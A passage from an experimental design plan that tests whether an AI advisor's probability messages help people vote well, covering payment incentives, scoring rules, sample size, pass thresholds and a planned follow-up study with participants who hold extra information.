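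Designers should also check how much more people can earn by using the information they are given. In the bus experiment, using the charts perfectly raised the expected payment by only 2% to 7%, so people had little reason to study them. Here, participants get $3 for taking part and 50 cents for each vote for the option with the lower expected cost. Someone who ignores the messages makes about $6, and someone who uses them perfectly makes $9, or 50% more.

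The study also pays each participant for one of their probabilities, picked at random. The payment is $2 minus $20 × (r − q)², with a minimum of zero, so an error of 16.5 points costs 54 cents. People do best by giving their honest estimate, except perhaps if they expect to be off by more than about 30 points. No one can earn more than $11, so the payments total less than $10,000.

The main result for each group is the average share of the value captured. The researchers should include everyone they assigned, because dropping people who abandon the conversation with the AI would make that group look better. They plan to compare the full statement with bare numbers, and the check with the full statement alone. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, 300 people per group gives each comparison about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

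The other answers help explain wrong votes. If a participant's own probabilities imply the right vote but they cast the wrong one, they understood the forecast and had trouble choosing, so a recommendation might help. If their probabilities imply the wrong vote, the recall question may show whether they misread the message or didn't believe it. The analysis should also report the squared error for each branch and the error in the difference. It should report trust too, but trust should not count towards a pass.

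A message passes if it meets two conditions, which the researchers set in advance:

- The group captures at least 80% of the value, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. This corresponds to 90% correct votes.
- No more than 5% of the pairs of probabilities imply that restrictions raise the risk.

Both thresholds are judgments, and a board facing a larger loss could set stricter ones. An average score of 80% can also mean that four in five people vote perfectly and the rest ignore the forecast, so the researchers should publish the full spread of scores.

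A message that passes the first experiment would next need a second one, with people who know something the advisor doesn't. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that calibrated probabilities are a sufficient guide only for someone with no extra information. The member who knew about the new pipeline was right to question the 25%, but the first experiment would have marked that as an error. In the second experiment, some participants would receive a relevant fact that the advisor lacks, and others an irrelevant one. The right answer would be the probability that combines the forecast with the fact, and a good message would lead people to change their estimate only when the fact is relevant.
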